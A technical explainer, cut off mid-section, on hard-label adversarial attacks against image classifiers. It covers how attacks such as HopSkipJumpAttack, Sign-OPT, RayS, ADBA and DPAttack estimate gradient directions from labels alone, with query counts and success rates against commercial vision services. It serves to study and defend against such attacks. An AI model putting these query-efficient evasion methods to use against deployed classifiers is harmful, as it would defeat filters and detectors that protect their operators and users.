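# What hard-label feedback reveals about a model's gradients and decision boundaries

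## What can an attacker see when a model returns only a label?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or emails into spam and not spam. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, either a raw value (a logit) or a probability, and selects the class with the highest score. Many deployed systems hide the scores and return only the selected class, or a yes or no, which researchers call a hard label. A spam filter gives hard labels, and so does a public detector that reports whether a text carries a watermark.

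An attacker who can choose a model's inputs but sees only hard labels, without scores, can still work out the direction of the model's gradient at certain inputs, though never its length. The gradient is the vector that records how fast a score rises or falls as each part of the input changes. The standard way to fool a classifier is to follow the gradient to find a change to an image that is too small for people to notice but makes the model misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. This gradient is taken with respect to the model's input, unlike the parameter gradients that participants exchange in federated training, from which *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) reconstructed private training data.

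### Scores, margin and boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, give a convenient set of definitions. Write F_c(x) for the score of class c on input x, and suppose the attacker wants the model to return class t. The margin function is the score of t minus the score of its strongest rival:

S(x) = F_t(x) − max F_c(x), the maximum running over all classes c other than t.

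For an attacker who wants the model to return class t, let S(x) be the score of class t minus the highest score among the other classes. The model returns t when S(x) is positive. For an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, S(x) is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one. In both cases the label reveals the sign of S(x) but not its size. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S(x) = 0, and the boundary normal at a point is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary there. With two input features, the boundary is a curve. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the boundary is a surface with 150,527 dimensions.

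### Gradients, scores or labels only

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. A score-based attacker can only query the model, but each query returns confidence scores, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in score by the size of the change in input. A decision-based attacker gets only the label. If the attacker slightly changes an ordinary photograph of a cat, in any direction, the label is still "cat". *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label typically changes only at or near the decision boundary. The attacker therefore has to search in that narrow region.

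Real services often return something between a full set of class probabilities and a single label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes Google Cloud Vision, which returned "confidence scores" for a varying number of top classes, and Google Photos, which attached labels without any scores. It also reports how many queries an attack needed at different levels of access. The target was a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and each attack had to produce one particular wrong class. The median was 11,550 queries when all class probabilities were visible, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label.

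The label-only attack needed so many queries because it had to estimate a score from labels alone. It repeatedly added random noise to the image, recorded how well the target class held its rank, and used the average in place of the missing probability. The gap of more than 200 times between the fewest and most queries is therefore specific to one algorithm from 2018, and later attacks have greatly reduced it.

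### What no number of queries can settle

Suppose the attacker could ask about every possible input. The reward would be a complete map of which label goes where. Two models with the same map are indistinguishable, however much their scores differ. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, state two simple cases: multiply all logits by the same positive number, or add the same affine function of the input to all of them, and every label stays as it was. The addition cancels out of the margin. The multiplication does not, and the multiplier may even vary from input to input. Let h(x) be any smooth function that is positive everywhere, and replace S by hS. The product rule gives

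∇(hS) = h∇S + S∇h.

On the boundary, S is zero, so the last term drops out and the new gradient is the old one times a positive number, which changes its length but not its direction. Away from the boundary, the last term remains, and a suitable choice of h can turn the gradient at a given input into any vector.

For example, suppose a filter with two input features, x₁ and x₂, accepts an input when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive and rejects it otherwise. The attacker wants acceptance, so this expression is the margin function. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5, and the boundary is a straight line with normal (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the margin by exp(−x₁), which is always positive, gives a distorted copy of the filter that accepts and rejects exactly the same inputs.

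| Input | Where it lies, for both filters | Gradient of the plain filter | Gradient of the distorted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | on the boundary | (3, 4) | (1.10, 1.47) |
| (−1, 2) | on the boundary | (3, 4) | (8.15, 10.87) |
| (1, 2) | in the accepted region | (3, 4) | (−1.10, 1.47) |

At both boundary points, the two filters' gradients point along (0.6, 0.8), but the copy's gradient has length 1.84 at one point and 13.59 at the other. At (1, 2), even the gradients' directions differ, and raising x₁ increases the plain filter's margin but lowers the copy's. No query lets the attacker tell which of the two filters is returning the labels.

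Cubing the margin S preserves its sign, so the labels stay the same, but the gradient of S³ is 3S²∇S, which is zero all along the boundary. An attacker can still find the boundary and its normal, but the gradient there has no direction to compare with the normal. Recovering gradient directions from labels therefore requires a nonzero gradient at the boundary, which Chen and colleagues assume explicitly in their convergence analysis.

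Providers routinely rescale scores. Temperature scaling, a popular correction for over-confident classifiers, multiplies all logits by one positive number. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear correction of the scores that leaves every hard prediction unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels could not detect it.

One-bit compressed sensing is a parallel problem in signal processing, in which an engineer tries to recover an unknown vector from the signs of its inner products with known vectors. Multiplying the unknown vector by a positive number changes none of the signs, so, as *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Greedy Algorithms* (2013) notes, the engineer can recover at most its direction. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) recovers the length too by adding known, non-zero offsets before taking the sign. An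 attacker can't use this method to find the length of the gradient. Stepping off the boundary does add an offset to the margin, but to first order that offset is the length of the step along the normal times the length of the gradient, so the attacker can't know the offset without already knowing the gradient's length.

Not knowing the gradient's length does little to stop an attacker who only wants to change the label. Near the boundary, the shortest way across runs along the normal, and the attacker can determine the normal from the labels.

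### Finding one boundary point

The attacker first has to reach the decision boundary, which takes few queries. Chen and colleagues use a binary search that starts from two inputs with different labels. The attacker queries the label of the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length.

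An attacker can search for the boundary of the filter above along the line from (0, 0), which the filter rejects, to (1, 2), which it accepts. The filter accepts the midpoint, so the search moves to the half nearer (0, 0). It rejects the next input, a quarter of the way along, and each further query halves the remaining interval. After ten queries, the attacker knows that the crossing lies between 0.4541 and 0.4551 of the way along. The true crossing is at 5/11, or about 0.4545. The distorted copy gives the same answers to all ten queries.

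The search runs along a line, so the number of queries it needs hardly depends on the size of the input. For Euclidean distance, Chen and colleagues stop when the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its starting length, where d is the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that takes 26 queries. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

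An attacker queries the midpoint of the line because the label there has the most mutual information with the location of the boundary. Mutual information is the average reduction, in bits, of the uncertainty about one quantity from observing another. Suppose the line crosses the boundary once, and the crossing is equally likely to lie in any of eight equal segments, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. A query at the midpoint leaves four segments, or 2 bits, so the label supplies 1 bit. A query at the end of the first segment has a one in eight chance of identifying the segment that contains the crossing, which supplies all 3 bits. Otherwise, it leaves seven segments and supplies only 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, about half what the midpoint query supplies. A label that the attacker could have predicted supplies no information, so queries far from the boundary are mostly wasted.

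Researchers use cosine similarity to measure how good a particular reconstruction of the gradient is, which bits do not show. They multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, add the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (−3, 4) this is (−9 + 16) / (5 × 5) = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. A value of 1 means that the estimate points in exactly the right direction, and 0 is no better than chance. The measure ignores length, which is appropriate because the attacker can never learn the gradient's length. The gradients of the two filters also have a similarity of 0.28 at (1, 2), but on the boundary their similarity is 1.

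### The Boundary Attack and after

Label-only attacks on linear classifiers date from the mid-2000s. Attackers could target neural networks indirectly, by training a substitute network on labels obtained from the target and then attacking the substitute. This worked on handwritten digits, but nobody had shown that it scaled to complex photographs. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which they described as the first effective attack on large image networks to use only the final decision.

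The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image in steps. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original constant, with a small move towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack keeps the step; otherwise it discards the step and draws another. The sideways moves also indicate how flat the boundary is. Where it is nearly flat at the scale of the steps, about half of these moves should stay on the misclassified side, and the attack shortens its steps when the share falls well below that.

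The label-only attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from attacks with full access to the gradient. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the median squared distance per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both gradient-based attacks. But the label-only attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations.

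Brendel and colleagues also tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, a defence that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the training loss nearly vanishes. The defence had initially cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded, while a simple gradient attack in the same comparison failed outright. The Boundary Attack's median squared perturbation rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on handwritten digits, and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Brendel and colleagues call these sizes "fairly similar", which understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the figure more than doubled. Some change was to be expected, because a distilled network is newly trained and has its own boundary.

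Discarding rejected steps wastes the labels they returned, and later attacks use those labels. *Sign-OPT* (2019) treats the distance to the boundary as a function of direction, and uses one query to learn whether a slight turn makes that distance longer or shorter. HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, estimates the gradient from the labels of points around a boundary point. NIST wrote in 2025 that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a figure that covers attacks that use scores as well as those that use only labels.

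The accelerated search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* outperformed 13 earlier methods in tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model based on CLIP, a network trained on images and text together. Two more label-only attacks appeared in 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* in January and *GuidedRay* in September.

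### Why a defender should measure the leak

When a defender tests a model with the best available attack, the failure rate depends on how good attack algorithms have become. In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues (2023) built the strongest attack then known for systems that return the scores of the top few classes, but it still did worse than attacks that use only the label. The top scores include the label and so contain at least as much information. The attack did worse because the algorithms for using those scores were less developed. A provider who judged safety by success rates would wrongly conclude that publishing the scores makes a model safer.

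NIST describes the same problem across the field, where defences have looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It also notes that the widely used learning algorithms lack information-theoretic security proofs like those that parts of cryptography rely on. A valid upper limit on the bits each label can reveal would therefore be useful, since it would also apply to attacks that nobody has written yet.

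Attackers can also use the boundary for more than adversarial examples. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that a model's training examples tend to lie farther from its boundary than other inputs do, so an attacker who measures the distance can guess whether a given record was in the training data. In some cases this outperformed earlier attacks that used scores. Another use is to extract the model itself. Several papers had called label-only output a defence against copying a network exactly, according to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), but Ito and colleagues have since extracted small trained networks from labels. A system could pass every test with adversarial examples and still be vulnerable to both attacks.

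Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*, proposed using mutual information to measure how much a gradient estimate reveals about the structure of the data. Any such measurement must specify which unknown quantity the information is about. For example, ten labels from a binary search can provide ten bits about where a line crosses the decision boundary while revealing almost nothing about the direction of the boundary's normal at that point.

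## How do labels turn into an estimate of the gradient?

Once a binary search has found a boundary point, the attacker still has to learn which way the boundary faces there. The attacker steps a short distance in a random direction and queries the model. The model returns the outcome the attacker wants if the step leans towards the boundary normal, and the old label if it leans away. One label narrows down the normal very little, but many together yield a gradient estimate. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJumpAttack combines the labels by plain averaging.

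### Averaging signed directions

Let x be a boundary point. The attacker draws n random vectors u₁, …, uₙ of length 1, with every direction equally likely, and queries the probes x + δuᵢ, where δ is a small probe size. Write φᵢ = +1 if the model returns the desired outcome for probe i, and φᵢ = −1 if it does not. The gradient estimate is

ĝ = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φₙuₙ) / n.

A direction with the label −1 enters the average reversed, so it also ends up pointing to the attacker's side.

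The filter from the previous section, which accepts an input when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive, has a boundary point at (1, 0.5) and the normal (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the attacker probes from that point along (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The filter accepts the first two probes and rejects the third, so the attacker reverses the third direction to (0.8, 0.6). The three vectors average to (0.40, 0.47), which has a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the normal. A few labels are enough when the input has two values, but the same method is far less accurate for an image, which has thousands.

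### Why the probes have to be short

If the boundary curves, a long probe can land on the wrong side of it even though it leans the right way. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues limits the damage:

cosine similarity of the expected estimate ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The expected estimate is the average the attacker would get from unlimited probes of size δ. The input has d values, and ‖∇S‖ is the length of the margin function's gradient at x. Over a distance r, that gradient changes by at most Lr. If the gradient is constant, L is zero, the boundary is flat, and the expected estimate points exactly along the normal at any probe size.

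The ratio ‖∇S‖/L is roughly the distance over which the gradient could change by as much as its own magnitude. Rescaling the margin multiplies ‖∇S‖ and L by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

The proof divides the probe directions into two opposite caps and a band between them. In the cap around the gradient, the slope of the margin outweighs any curvature, so the label is certainly +1, and in the opposite cap it is certainly −1 for the same reason. In the band, where |∇S·u| is below Lδ/2, curvature could produce either label. In many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so for a given δ the share of probes in the band grows like √d. A typical probe's component along the gradient also shrinks like 1/√d. The possible error relative to the signal therefore grows like δd, and the cosine similarity can fall by an amount proportional to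 the square of that error.

The attacker has to shrink δ in proportion to 1/d to keep the guarantee from weakening as images get larger. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a guaranteed similarity of 0.9 requires a δ below about two millionths of ‖∇S‖/L. Probes ten times as long lower the bound to −9, which guarantees nothing because a cosine cannot fall below −1. But the theorem assumes the worst about every label in the band, so longer probes may still work on a real model.

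If the probes are too short, every label is the same, because the binary search stops near the boundary rather than exactly on it and the probes don't reach across. A probe of size δ runs almost parallel to the boundary, so it moves only about δ/√d towards the boundary. In an image with 150,528 values, if the starting point is off the boundary by 1% of the probe size, only about one probe in 19,000 crosses. If it is off by 0.1%, about 35% of probes cross.

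Chen and colleagues therefore base both the probe size and the precision of the binary search on D, the attacker's current distance from the original image. The probe size is D/d, and the search stops within D/d^(3/2) of the boundary. At worst, this leaves about one probe in six on the far side. They also subtract the average label from each label before combining the labels with the directions. If 90 of 100 probes return +1, the average label is 0.8, so each +1 counts as 0.2 and each −1 counts as −1.8. The ten rare labels together then carry as much weight as the other ninety.

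They tested these choices on a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Their chosen probe size gave a higher average cosine similarity to the true gradient than the other sizes they tried, which ranged from a hundredth to a hundred times as large. Subtracting the average label helped most when the probe size was far from the chosen one.

The resulting probes are tiny. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the attacker's current image is at a distance of 10 from the ImageNet original, a probe changes a typical value by about two ten-millionths. An ordinary image file stores values in steps of 1/255, so a service that accepts only such files would round the probes away.

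### How accurate is an estimate from n labels?

Theorem 2 assumes unlimited probes. When an attacker has a limited number of probes, the gradient estimate has a different error, the scatter from having too few labels. Chen and colleagues do not give a formula for this scatter, but for a flat boundary, we can derive one from their estimator in a few lines.

Split each random direction u into a part b along the normal and a sideways remainder. On a flat boundary the label is the sign of b. The product φu therefore has a part |b| along the normal, which is never negative, and a sideways part that is equally likely to point any way. In d dimensions |b| averages about √(2/(πd)), and taking the mean of n probes preserves that. The sideways parts largely cancel. Each has an average squared length of (d−1)/d, and the mean of n of them has a squared length of about (d−1)/(dn). The ratio of the squared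 sideways length to the squared length along the normal is π(d−1)/(2n), so

cosine similarity ≈ [1 + π(d−1)/(2n)]^(−1/2).

The probe size has dropped out, and so has the direction of the gradient.

| Labels averaged | Handwritten digit (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 photograph (d = 3,072) | ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
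| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

When the number of labels equals the number of input values, d, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.62 for any large d, which corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees. Reaching a similarity of 0.9 on the ImageNet photograph takes about a million labels.

The formula can be checked against a published result in the case of a single label. With n = 1, the estimate is u or −u, so its similarity to the normal is |b|, and the proof of Theorem 2 gives the exact average of |b|. In three dimensions that average is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.49. In 150,528 dimensions both are 0.0021.

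A similarity of 0.02 is useful in so many dimensions. A random direction typically has a similarity to the gradient of about 0.0026 in magnitude, and is as likely to point the wrong way as the right one. An estimate from a hundred labels has about eight times that similarity and points the right way.

HopSkipJumpAttack works with estimates of roughly this quality. It uses 100√t probes in round t, so 25,000 queries allow about 50 rounds, and the largest batch has just over 700 probes. On a flat boundary, the expected similarity for an ImageNet photograph would therefore stay below 0.06 in every round. The attack compensates for these inaccurate estimates by taking many steps.

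### What HopSkipJumpAttack achieved

In each round, the attacker estimates the gradient at the current boundary point and steps in that direction, halving the step until the model returns the desired outcome. A binary search back towards the original image then finds the next boundary point. Chen and colleagues prove that this loop converges if the attacker has the exact gradient. Their proof does not cover gradients estimated from labels, so the evidence that the full attack works is experimental.

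The researchers tested Sign-OPT on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using 1,000 test images from each of the first three and 100 from ImageNet. They compared it with the Boundary Attack and with Sign-OPT's forerunner, Opt Attack, which measures each distance to the boundary with a full binary search. The table gives median Euclidean distances from the original image for two of the networks.

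| Network and goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, any wrong class | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, chosen class | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
| | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, any wrong class | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
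| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, chosen class | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

This was a large improvement in 2019. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack produced images closer to the originals with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. At a distance of 0.84, a typical pixel value changes by about half a brightness level out of 255, which nobody would see. Making the model predict a chosen class was much harder, and on ImageNet the attack could not match gradient-based attacks at this within 25,000 queries.

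The attack also worked on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient. Chen and colleagues used one to classify handwritten digits after rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. With the rounding threshold at 0.5, the attack's median distance fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was still 5 after 25,000. The average of signed directions can be computed for any classifier, and it points towards the side where the desired label is more common. Where the boundary is smooth and the gradient on it is not zero, the average also points in the direction of the gradient.

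### Asking whether the boundary gets closer

*Sign-OPT* measures distance from the original image x₀ instead of from a boundary point. For a direction θ of length 1, let g(θ) be the distance from x₀ to the boundary along θ. To test whether the boundary is nearer along a slightly turned direction θ + εu, the attacker moves a distance g(θ) from x₀ in that direction and makes one query. Opt Attack needed tens of queries for the same comparison. If the model still returns the correct label, the boundary is farther away in the new direction, and the sign is +1. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer, and the sign is −1. The attacker multiplies each u by its sign, adds up the results, and turns θ in the opposite direction to the sum.

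These signs carry information about the same boundary normal. Along the boundary the margin S stays at zero, so if u is perpendicular to θ, a small turn towards u changes the distance at the rate

−g(θ) (∇S·u) / (∇S·θ).

The denominator is positive because the attacker's margin rises where the ray crosses into the wrong class, so each sign is the opposite of the sign of ∇S·u. Sign-OPT estimates the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the ray, and the flat-boundary formula still applies with one dimension fewer. At the nearest boundary point, the ray runs along the normal, so the perpendicular part is zero and the search cannot reduce the distance further.

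The paper's guarantee is much weaker than the flat-boundary result. After T rounds with Q probes each, the average length of the gradient of g is at most on the order of √(d/T) + d/√Q. The second term makes this bound useful only once Q grows like d², whereas on a flat boundary, a number of labels proportional to d is enough to reach any fixed similarity.

An average can contradict some of the labels that went into it. *Sign-OPT* therefore also tries a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, to find the shortest vector z that agrees with every label by a fixed margin. (The paper prints the condition as z·u ≥ y, where y is the sign, but this does not force z·u to be negative when y is −1. The usual form is y(z·u) ≥ 1.) The two versions needed about the same number of queries. This is expected in high dimensions, because a few hundred random vectors are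 almost perpendicular to one another, so the shortest vector that agrees with all the signs is nearly proportional to the signed sum.

In the paper's tests, Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at the start, but Sign-OPT caught up and ended with slightly smaller changes to the image.

### Flipping signs

Many attackers face a different limit, which lets them change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The best attack under this limit often uses the full amount on every pixel, so its direction is a list of plus and minus signs. RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu published in 2020, searches for that list directly. It starts with all plus signs and flips one block of signs at a time, first halves of the list, then quarters, then eighths. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction.

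If the boundary is flat, the distance to it from x₀ along a sign vector v is −S(x₀)/(∇S·v). Flipping the signs in a block of v shortens this distance exactly when the sum of gradient entry times sign over that block is negative. Comparing the distances before and after a flip therefore reveals the sign of one signed sum of gradient entries, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack obtains the sign of a random combination of them.

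Take an input with four values, a gradient of (3, −1, −2, 4) and a margin of −0.6. With v = (1, 1, 1, 1), the product ∇S·v is 4 and the boundary is 0.15 away. Flipping the signs in either half of v brings the product to zero, so the ray never meets the boundary, and RayS rejects both flips. It then tries single entries. Flipping the second raises the product to 6, and flipping the third as well raises it to 10, while flipping either of the others lowers it. The search ends at (1, −1, −1, 1), with the boundary 0.06 away. This vector matches the sign of every gradient entry but doesn't recover their sizes. Its cosine similarity to the gradient is 0.91, the highest possible for a sign vector.

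RayS measures each distance by binary search, which takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker only needs to know which of two candidate directions has the nearer boundary. Its attack tries both directions at the same distance. If the label changes for only one, that direction has the nearer boundary and the comparison ends. If the label changes for both, the attacker tries a shorter distance, and if it changes for neither, a longer one.

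The best distance to try is the median of the likely boundary distances. Each candidate then has an even chance of changing the label, so if the two candidates' boundary distances are independent, half of all trials decide the comparison. A comparison therefore takes two trials on average, or four queries. In practice, the median version needed between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison. With changes limited to 0.05 per pixel value and a maximum of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on more than 99% of images for each of six ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries was 273, compared with 721 for RayS.

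In the same comparison, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeds on only 12.7% of images on ResNet-50, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues reported a median change of 0.017 per pixel value on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well within the 0.05 limit. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* later reported success rates for HopSkipJumpAttack of 20.5% after 500 queries and 21.0% after 5,000, although the attack keeps refining its result as it runs. Newer network weights or a version of the attack built for Euclidean distance might explain part of the gap. Until someone reruns these tests, they are poor evidence that sign flipping beats gradient estimation by so much.

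### A theorem about guessing

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* sets out to explain why sign flipping works. Its first theorem concerns an attacker who draws m sign vectors at random. It claims that at least one of them has a cosine similarity of ζ or more to the gradient, with probability at least 1 − η, provided that

m ≥ −ln(η) · exp(Cdζ²)

for some constant C of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with C = 1, a similarity of 0.1 and an even chance of success, the paper prints the result as "1.5^13" queries. That would be 195. The formula actually gives about 1.5 × 10¹³, or 15 trillion.

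The misprint is easy to correct, but the proof also has a gap. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the chance that a random vector is good enough, while the theorem needs a lower limit. The chance is zero for some gradients, because the similarity of a sign vector to a gradient cannot exceed the sum of the gradient's absolute entries divided by the product of √d and the gradient's length. If a CIFAR-10 gradient has a single non-zero entry, this limit is 0.018, so no number of draws will reach 0.1. The figure of 15 trillion is also wrong for gradients where 0.1 is possible. The proof drops a factor of one half from the exponent, and a normal approximation gives about 50 million draws for a gradient spread evenly over all entries.

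Even a correct count would not measure what labels reveal, because this attacker draws every vector without using any label. At a flat boundary, averaging 49 labels gives the same similarity of 0.1. Rounding the estimate to plus and minus signs reduces the similarity by about a fifth, so the attacker then needs 77 labels in total to reach 0.1. Finding the boundary point by binary search adds about 18 queries.

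The second theorem, which covers the block-by-block search in RayS, gives a lower limit on how well the final signs agree with those of the gradient. It assumes that in each round RayS picks a block with close to the greatest influence, meaning the sum of the absolute gradient entries in the block. But the effect of a flip depends on the signed sum, in which entries can cancel. In the four-value example, the first half has an influence of 4 and the second half an influence of 6, yet flipping either one changes the product by the same amount. Because of this cancellation, which the paper describes as a weakness of RayS, the theorem assumes much of what it would need to prove.

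### Knowing something before the first query

The paper's own attack, DPAttack, begins with a guess that requires no queries. It cuts the original image into small blocks and splits each block into spatial frequencies, as JPEG compression does. Then it measures how much each frequency varies from block to block, draws random noise with the same variation, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs. The result has long runs of equal signs. DPAttack refines it by flipping groups of whole runs, so it has between 6,000 and 20,000 units to search on ImageNet instead of about 150,000 separate values.

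A third theorem states that this starting direction agrees with the gradient's signs better than chance if the model is most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image. The evidence for that condition is mixed. For brightness, the image component to which the tested models were most sensitive, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on ViT-B-32, an image transformer, but 0.03 on ResNet-50. The attack still did well on ResNet-50, so something else probably explains part of the starting direction's success.

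Two further theorems compare the refinement with repeated halving. They assume that the gradient's signs also form coherent blocks, and that the starting direction already agrees with them better than chance. Under those assumptions, a search along the runs agrees with the gradient at least as well as repeated halving does after any number of queries. It also needs fewer queries when the runs closely match the gradient's blocks. Measurements on ImageNet networks give some reason to doubt the assumption about blocks. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, the sign changed at almost every value in convolutional networks and about every two values in transformers.

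DPAttack's lead over ADBA was larger with very few queries. On 200 images classified by ResNet-50, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.05, the version of DPAttack that adapts its block size to each image succeeded on 55.0% within 50 queries and 97.5% within 1,000, compared with 22.5% and 93.5% for ADBA. TtBA, a 2025 attack that estimates the boundary normal, succeeded on 32.5% within 1,000 queries and 67.5% within 5,000. On a CLIP model, DPAttack succeeded on 50.0% of images within 100 queries and ADBA on 20.5%. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were harder to fool. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images against one such ImageNet network and 21.0% against a CIFAR-10 one.

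The paper also reports tests on four commercial image-labelling services, under the same limit per pixel value:

| Service | ADBA: success rate | ADBA: median queries | DPAttack: success rate | DPAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |

These success rates are poor measures of how accurately the labels revealed the gradient. A version of DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeded on 20.5% of the ResNet-50 images within five queries, although that block size had scored best across the tests. On a flat boundary, a gradient estimate from five labels has a cosine similarity of about 0.005 with the true gradient. The attack must have got most of its direction from assumptions about images that were made before the first query.

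An attacker also doesn't need an accurate gradient to change a label. Earlier experiments with SignHunter, an attack that uses scores, found that the correct signs for the top 20 to 30% of gradient entries were enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* measured accuracy directly, by tracking the cosine similarity between the search direction and the signs of the true gradient over 1,000 ImageNet images. DPAttack had a higher similarity than RayS and ADBA throughout, and a version that started from the same direction but split it into fixed blocks improved much more slowly.

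## How many bits does a label carry, and how many queries does that require?

Averaging takes about a million labels to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 on an ImageNet photograph. A better algorithm might need fewer, but information theory sets a minimum for every possible attack. That minimum is the number of bits needed to find a direction to a given accuracy, divided by the maximum number of bits each label can supply.

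### What one label can carry

The entropy of a label is the attacker's uncertainty about it, in bits, before the model answers. If the model returns label k with probability pₖ, the entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + p_K log₂(1/p_K).

The label's entropy, H, reaches its maximum of log₂ K bits when all K labels are equally likely. Learning a label cannot remove more uncertainty about the gradient than there was about the label itself, so the label's mutual information with the gradient is at most H. These limits add up across queries, so n labels carry at most n log₂ K bits, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

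A classifier with 1,000 classes can reveal just under 10 bits per query, but attackers usually get much less. Near a typical boundary point the model returns one of only two classes, and HopSkipJumpAttack records only whether the label is the desired one, so a query yields at most 1 bit.

A binary label carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the attacker starts slightly off a flat boundary in d dimensions. A random probe of length δ changes the distance to the boundary by an amount with a standard deviation of about δ/√d. The table shows how the information per label falls as the starting point gets farther from the boundary.

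| Distance from the boundary, in standard deviations of the probe's movement | Probes that cross | Entropy per label | Labels needed, relative to a start on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.63 bits | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.16 bits | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.015 bits | 44 |

When the starting point is two standard deviations from the boundary, a label that signals a crossing carries 5.5 bits but occurs only once in 44 queries on average, and every other label carries 0.03 bits. Chen and colleagues run their binary search until the starting point is at most one standard deviation away, so on a flat boundary each probe's label has an entropy of at least 0.63 bits.

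The last column uses the flat-boundary formula for averaging, with p(1 − p)/f² in place of the factor π/2, where p is the share of probes that cross the boundary and f is the height of the standard normal curve at the given distance. The column assumes a large batch of probes and an attacker who subtracts the average label, as Chen and colleagues do.

### What a direction costs

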